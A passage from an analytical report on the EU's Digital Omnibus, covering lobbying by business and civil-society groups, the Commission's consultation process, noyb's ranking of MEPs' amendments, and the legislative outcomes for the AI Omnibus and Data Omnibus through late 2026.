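The Commission's argument that the package helps small firms relies on other provisions. Small companies would be exempt from some duties on switching between cloud providers. The AI Omnibus also extends simpler documentation and lighter fines from small and medium-sized companies to slightly larger ones. Neither measure would benefit Google. A fixed cost, such as a lawyer's bill for interpreting the GDPR, is also a greater burden for a company with 20 employees than for one with 100,000. But the new rules would reduce that cost only if they were clearer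 than the old ones, and the EU's data protection authorities expect the new definition of personal data to make the law harder to apply.

The savings estimates do not settle whether the package serves large technology companies. The Jacques Delors Centre criticises the Commission for counting business savings from a limited number of amendments while leaving out the costs of adaptation, enforcement and lost information for consumers. Dropping the AI registration duty, for instance, would save about €100 per company, or €148,500 a year in total. That is trivial even for a start-up, let alone Google. Any larger benefit would go to providers that do not want outsiders to question their decision that a system is not high-risk.

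BEUC's argument is therefore persuasive on the changes to personal data and AI training, but much weaker on the relief aimed at small firms. European companies would not necessarily lose, either. An advertising firm in Paris could use the narrower definition of personal data as readily as an American firm could, and an insurer could use the looser rule on automated decisions.

Many businesses, meanwhile, think they are getting too little. On the day the package came out, CCIA said the Commission "must be bolder", according to The Brussels Times' *EU wants fewer cookies*. By July 2026, companies were calling the whole simplification drive too slow, costly and complicated, according to *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026), which summarises Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies. Richard Longden of the chemicals company INEOS said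 the EU was "hardwired" to make rules and poor at removing them. The 2026 complaints cover about a dozen omnibus packages, many of them unrelated to technology. They show that businesses did not get everything they wanted, but those businesses could still benefit from the changes.

### How the Commission prepared the proposal

The Commission's "Better Regulation" rules call for broad public consultation and an impact assessment, which compares policy options and their effects. For the Digital Omnibus, the Commission published a staff paper with savings estimates instead of a full assessment. It argued that the amendments were targeted and technical and left no real options to compare. The Jacques Delors Centre answers that the Commission could at least have compared each change with leaving the law as it was. The word "technical" is also hard to defend for the third sentence of the new definition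 of personal data, which a Commission representative reportedly said was meant to overrule the Court.

The Commission can defend its consultation record better than its critics sometimes acknowledge. Its slides for national governments, published by the Council of the EU, list three public consultations (on AI, cybersecurity and data), the call for evidence, a panel of small businesses, reality checks and "implementation dialogues", in which commissioners meet the people affected by a law. Anyone could also comment on the finished proposal until 13 March 2026, according to COMMUNIA's *Consultation submission*.

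Digital-rights groups did take part in the consultations. In its reply to the call for evidence, EDRi (2025) complained of extremely short timelines and of reality checks aimed at industry. It raised a more serious objection in November, after the leaks, when it wrote with noyb and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that the Commission was considering changes it had neither announced nor included in its consultations, according to CADE's *Civil society groups warn EU*. The groups could answer the Commission's questions about simplifying data law, but they could not have learned from those questions that it planned to change the definition of personal data. They could comment on the actual text only after the Commission had adopted it.

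Business representatives also outnumbered those from civil society in the implementation dialogues held by commissioners, making up 71.1% of participants against 11.3%, according to The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda*. The figures do not separate the digital dialogues from the others, or large technology companies from other businesses such as farms or chemical firms. They support the complaint that business had privileged access, but not the narrower complaint that Big Tech did.

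The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates complaints about EU institutions. In November 2025, she found maladministration in similar shortcuts the Commission had taken when preparing three other sets of proposals, on companies' sustainability duties (the first omnibus), migrant smuggling and farm policy. The Commission had skipped impact assessments and public consultations because it considered the proposals urgent, but its rules did not define urgency. It gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the sustainability omnibus.

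Anjinho closed the cases on 23 June 2026 with the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026). The Commission maintained that it had objective reasons to act urgently. It agreed to record and explain future exemptions and to consider clearer criteria for urgency. Anjinho found one of its suggested criteria, "political context", too vague. She remained concerned that urgent procedures could become the normal way of making EU law.

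She does not appear to have ruled on the Digital Omnibus, and her findings apply to it only in part. The Commission defended the Digital Omnibus's missing assessment mainly by arguing that the changes were technical, not that they were urgent, and it consulted the public more than it had on the sustainability package. But her doubt that a call for evidence is enough does apply. Such a call comes before the Commission has worked out its options, and she wanted people to be able to comment on the options it prefers. The Commission let people comment on its most disputed GDPR changes only after it had published the proposal.

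The Commission is now revising its consultation rules. Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) warn in *By invitation only*, a study of the sustainability omnibus for Transparency International EU, that the revision would let a single commissioner grant exemptions from consultation. It would also set no requirements for balance or transparency in reality checks, the format the Commission used for the Digital Omnibus.

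## How the groups campaigned and what changed

After the Commission published the Digital Omnibus, its opponents had to decide whether to ask Parliament and the Council to reject the proposals or to amend them. Demanding rejection concedes nothing, but it gives a group little influence over the text if the law passes anyway. A group that drafts amendments may win some of them, but legislators can then cite its involvement to justify passing the rest.

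EDRi called for the Digital Omnibus to be rejected but also proposed changes to its text. On 17 March 2026, after a first Council draft of the Data Omnibus had dropped several of the changes EDRi feared most, it called the deletions "welcome news" but said in the same article that the safest course was still to reject the Digital Omnibus entirely. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* goes through the Council's text article by article and nearly always recommends rejecting any change. For some articles, it adds a fallback in case negotiators keep the provision. For example, EDRi wanted to remove the new ground for refusing people's requests to see their own data. If that ground stayed, EDRi proposed adding a sentence saying that a request is not abusive merely because it is broad or exploratory, or because the person wants to check that an organisation is using their data lawfully.

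The habit of rejecting every change led to at least one odd recommendation. In its assessment, EDRi accepts that the Council had made the AI exception for sensitive data stricter than the Commission's version, yet it recommends the Commission's text as "clearer and more protective". Unless EDRi meant to recommend the existing GDPR instead, a negotiator who followed this advice would have weakened the safeguards.

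By November 2026, EDRi still wanted Parliament to reject the Data Omnibus in full, according to *EU:s nya dataskyddsregler* (Alexandersson, 2026). If work on the proposal continued, EDRi wanted members to block the changes that weaken rights and keep those that cut unnecessary administration. The wider European coalition was urging Parliament and governments to reject only the contested parts, heise online's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) reported on 30 November.

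### Letters, a hearing and legal analysis

The groups sent their first letter to the Commission in November 2025. In June 2026, more than 20 organisations wrote to the member states, which were then negotiating the Council's position. According to The Good Lobby's *Digital simplification must not become deregulation* (2026), they warned governments against deleting a provision from the articles and then bringing it back through recitals or guidance. The Council's first draft had given them reason to worry, because it removed the Commission's power to decide when pseudonymised data fall outside the GDPR but gave the EDPB the task of issuing guidance on much the same question.

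The letter also asked governments to preserve and strengthen the browser signals for cookie choices. The Good Lobby publicised the letter on 16 June, two days before the Council draft that dropped the signals.

Parliament's civil liberties committee questioned Commission officials at a hearing on 26 January 2026. Andrews's account, *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*, mentions no speaker from civil society, but several members raised the groups' concerns. Michael McNamara, an Irish member and one of the rapporteurs steering the proposal through Parliament, said that many of the AI changes mirrored requests from US technology companies. He asked whether EU rules would now stand only until a powerful lobby or foreign government objected to them. Renate Nikolay, a senior official in the Commission's digital department, replied that the Commission had consulted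 for months and listened to European businesses.

Juan Fernando López Aguilar, a Spanish MEP, wanted the Commission to produce records showing how it had decided to revise laws not yet fully in force. Such records could help show whether lobbying caused the changes. Marina Kaljurand, a rapporteur on the Data Omnibus, objected that special rules on sensitive data for AI would end the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. Ana Gallego Torres, head of the Commission's justice department, answered that developing AI would not count as a legitimate interest in itself and that companies would still have to justify their use of the data.

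The groups also supplied legal analysis. noyb published its first report within days of the proposal and *Digital Omnibus Report V3* (2026) on 24 February. The latter compares existing law with the Commission's text, discusses the case law and gives examples of possible effects on people. The European Trade Union Institute's workplace study, which Turki described in November, came too late for the Council's position but in time for Parliament's. EDRi published a 54-page guide to the amendments that members of Parliament had proposed.

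noyb used sharper language when it wanted press attention. In September 2026, someone leaked a text on AI training from Ireland, which held the Council's rotating presidency. noyb's *KI* called the plan a "digital expropriation" of Europeans in the interest of AI companies. The German digital-rights news site netzpolitik.org repeated the phrase in its headline, and Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenschützer warnen vor Pauschalerlaubnis für KI-Training*, reported noyb's warning that the change would mainly help US corporations. The phrase goes further than the Council's later position, which kept people's right to object.

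The statement of 19 November 2026 had 100 signatories, a smaller but more varied group than the 133 behind the first letter. In the version LDH published, the 100 signatories argue that the "race for data for AI" is a pretext for weakening protection. They also say that reopening settled legal concepts would make the law more complex and less certain. The second argument could persuade a legislator who cares more about simplification than privacy.

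### noyb's ranking of members of Parliament

Members of Parliament proposed 1,840 amendments to the Data Omnibus, more than most voters or journalists could read. On 12 October 2026, noyb published grades for the more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and the ePrivacy rules. According to its *Ranking*, noyb judged whether each amendment would give people more or less privacy and whether it would simplify the law. Readers can look up members by country and political group.

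The scores appear in the *Data Privacy Ranking* on GDPR-OMNIBUS, a website noyb built for the purpose. The ranking gives each group three figures, and the score is always the third minus the first. The first therefore seems to count amendments that reduce privacy, and the third those that strengthen it. The middle figure does not affect the score. The last column below is the first figure divided by the group's total.

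| Political group | Reduce privacy | No effect on score | Strengthen privacy | Score | Share that reduce privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens/EFA | 8 | 47 | 25 | +17 | 10% |
| S&D (centre-left) | 25 | 105 | 37 | +12 | 15% |
| The Left | 12 | 57 | 24 | +12 | 13% |
| Renew (liberal) | 30 | 58 | 30 | 0 | 25% |
| ESN (far right) | 3 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 23% |
| Members without a group | 12 | 32 | 7 | −5 | 24% |
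| Patriots for Europe (nationalist right) | 49 | 44 | 24 | −25 | 42% |
| ECR (conservative) | 89 | 71 | 25 | −64 | 48% |
| EPP (centre-right) | 248 | 100 | 24 | −224 | 67% |

The EPP's score of −224 partly reflects how many amendments its members proposed. The share of each group's amendments that noyb marked as reducing privacy is a fairer comparison. The EPP ranks last on that measure, with two-thirds, against 10% to 15% for the three groups on the left. noyb would have had to misjudge many amendments to produce a gap that wide.

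The scores for individual members are less reliable. Five Patriots have the same figures (44, 44 and 24) and so the same score of −20, probably because they signed one joint set of amendments and the site counted the whole set for each of them. A member who adds a signature to colleagues' work can therefore rank below one who drafted a single damaging amendment alone. The scores also appear to treat all amendments as equal, so deleting the right to object to AI training would lower a member's score by one point, as would slightly loosening a phrase in a recital.

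noyb also decided what to measure against. It describes low-scoring members as trying to lower "current or proposed protections". By that standard, a member who wants to delete the browser setting for cookies could lose a point for preferring the law as it stands. noyb ranks resistance to the Commission's proposals separately, and Renew members hold five of the top ten places there even though their group scores zero overall. A voter who looked only at the main score would miss this.

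A third ranking lists "violations" of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and EPP members fill the top ten places. These violations are noyb's legal opinions, since amendments are only proposals and the Court of Justice decides whether a law breaches the Charter. noyb has also campaigned against most of the package, and an EPP member could reasonably call some of the amendments clarifications. The website lists the amendments, so readers can check the grades. The ranking is good evidence of where the political groups stand, but not of how members will vote on a compromise.

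### The AI Omnibus becomes law

Parliament moved quickly on the AI Omnibus. Its internal market and civil liberties committees approved a draft on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted in European Parliament*. The plenary adopted its negotiating position on 26 March by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Negotiators reached a deal with the Council early on 7 May. The committees backed the deal on 2 June by 93 to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026).

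Parliament was less united in the final vote on 16 June than it had been in March. The European Parliament's *AI Act* gives the result as 423 in favour and 57 against, with 174 abstentions. Support had fallen by 146 votes and abstentions had risen by 151, but only 12 more members voted against. Fewer than one in ten of the members who voted sided with the groups that wanted Parliament to reject the law.

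Szczepanski (2026) reports in *AI Omnibus* that the Patriots refused to support the final compromise. French members from Renew and the Socialists largely abstained, and the French Socialists voted against the text in the decisive vote on the trilogue agreement. The Patriots have about 85 members, so at least half of the 174 abstentions came from other members. The abstentions are weak evidence that the campaign had won members over, because a nationalist who thought the law still regulated companies too much and a Socialist who thought it protected people too little could both have abstained.

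EDRi, Access Now, Amnesty International and six other organisations published a joint assessment of the result. *The AI Omnibus*, a summary by AlgorithmWatch, one of the nine, reports their view that the law "should not have happened". They credit legislators with stopping what they consider one of the Commission's worst ideas, ending public registration for systems that providers themselves judge not to be high-risk. But providers will have to upload less information, which gives outsiders less to check. More broadly, the groups worry that reopening a law before it fully applies sets a precedent, because it gives companies that lost the first negotiation a second chance.

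In their assessment, the organisations also object to how the new law treats AI in machinery. The law moves these systems out of the AI Act's general high-risk rules and leaves them mainly to EU machinery law. Parliament says this removes an overlap, but the organisations reply that machinery law deals with physical safety and was not written for software that sets the pace of work or monitors workers. The AI Act separately lists some systems for monitoring workers and allocating tasks as high-risk, so those should remain covered. The gap is more likely to affect a packing robot that speeds up the line without assessing individual workers, especially if its maker describes this as optimisation.

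Legislators also added a ban, unrelated to saving companies money, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It followed a scandal in which users of xAI's Grok created thousands of sexualised images of women and children. BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026) welcomed the ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, as "long overdue". The joint assessment agrees that the harm is severe, but criticises legislators for putting the ban in a supposedly technical law while leaving other abuses legal, such as emotion recognition used on migrants. BEUC mainly criticised the delay to the high-risk duties, which lasts until August 2028 for AI in products such as toys and medical devices. It also criticised the extra four months, until 2 December 2026, that systems already on the market received to start labelling AI-made content.

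### The Data Omnibus in the Council and Parliament

The Council changed the Data Omnibus much more than the AI Omnibus. The Council's first draft, in February 2026, dropped the new definition of personal data, the broader definition of scientific research and the looser rule on automated decisions. It also gave data protection authorities, instead of the Commission, control over the lists of high-risk uses of data that require an impact assessment.

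Other provisions survived in a narrower form. The draft would let an organisation refuse a person's request for their data only if it could demonstrate an "abusive intention". Under the Commission's text, reasonable grounds to believe that the request was excessive could have been enough. The draft also limited an exemption from telling people how organisations use their data, so that it would cover only low-risk uses and people who already have the information.

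The Council agreed its position on 21 October. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that governments left the definition of personal data formally unchanged but added rules on pseudonymisation meant to make AI training easier, with guidance from the EDPB. Companies with a legitimate interest could also train AI on data they have not pseudonymised, and people could object. The Council rejected the browser signal and kept the existing ePrivacy rules, but it widened the list of purposes for which websites need no consent, such as measuring audiences. Once someone had accepted or refused cookies, a site would have to wait four months before asking again.

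Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against this position. Germany had got what it wanted on the browser signal, but it thought three months without a new cookie request was long enough and, according to government sources, wanted an impact assessment first. *Näringslivets uppmaning till medlemsstaterna*, from the Swedish employers' group Svenskt Näringsliv, also called on governments to stop the proposal. This was close to what EDRi was asking for, but the employers' reason was the opposite one, that the negotiations had moved away from the Commission's original ambition.

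Rudl expects Parliament to agree its position in February 2027, but as of 19 November neither the committees nor the plenary had a date for a vote. The trilogue can start only once Parliament has agreed its position, so every result on the Data Omnibus so far is provisional.

### Demands and results

| What the groups wanted | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| **AI Omnibus (law)** | |
| Keep public registration of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | Registration stays, but providers upload less information |
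| Start the high-risk duties in August 2026 | Duties start in December 2027 for sensitive areas and August 2028 for regulated products |
| Keep AI in machinery under the AI Act's high-risk rules | Machinery rules mainly apply instead |
| No such demand in the first open letter | New ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images |
| **Data Omnibus (Council position only)** | |
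| Keep the definition of personal data | Definition stays, with new rules and guidance on pseudonymisation |
| No easier route to AI training on personal data | Companies can rely on legitimate interest, and people can object |
| Make websites respect a browser's consent signal | No signal; more exceptions to cookie consent |

The groups' central demand, that the EU leave these laws alone, failed for the AI Omnibus and looks unlikely to succeed for the Data Omnibus. They did better on individual provisions, but others were usually asking for the same changes. The EDPB and EDPS came out against the new definition of personal data in the same month that the Council's draft dropped it. EDRi itself gave some of the credit to academics and data protection authorities. The authorities may well have mattered more than the groups, because governments find it harder to dismiss a warning about legal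 uncertainty from a regulator than from a campaigner.

Some members of Parliament also had their own political reasons to oppose the plan and did not need persuading, though the groups may have supplied some of their arguments. Agence Europe's *European Parliament up in arms over Commission’s plan* reports objections from liberal, Green and Left members. Leïla Chaibi, a French member of the Left, planned a written question about US lobbying with around thirty co-signatories.

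On the provisions compared here, the groups succeeded when the authorities agreed with them and no large government expected serious harm to its own companies, though a handful of cases cannot prove a rule. On registration and the definition of personal data, the groups and the authorities wanted the same thing and largely got it. On AI training, where the authorities asked mainly for minor changes, the Council sided with neither BEUC nor EDRi. The authorities' support was not always enough, because they also wanted fewer cookie banners, but the Council removed the browser signal after Germany and France warned of harm to the European economy.
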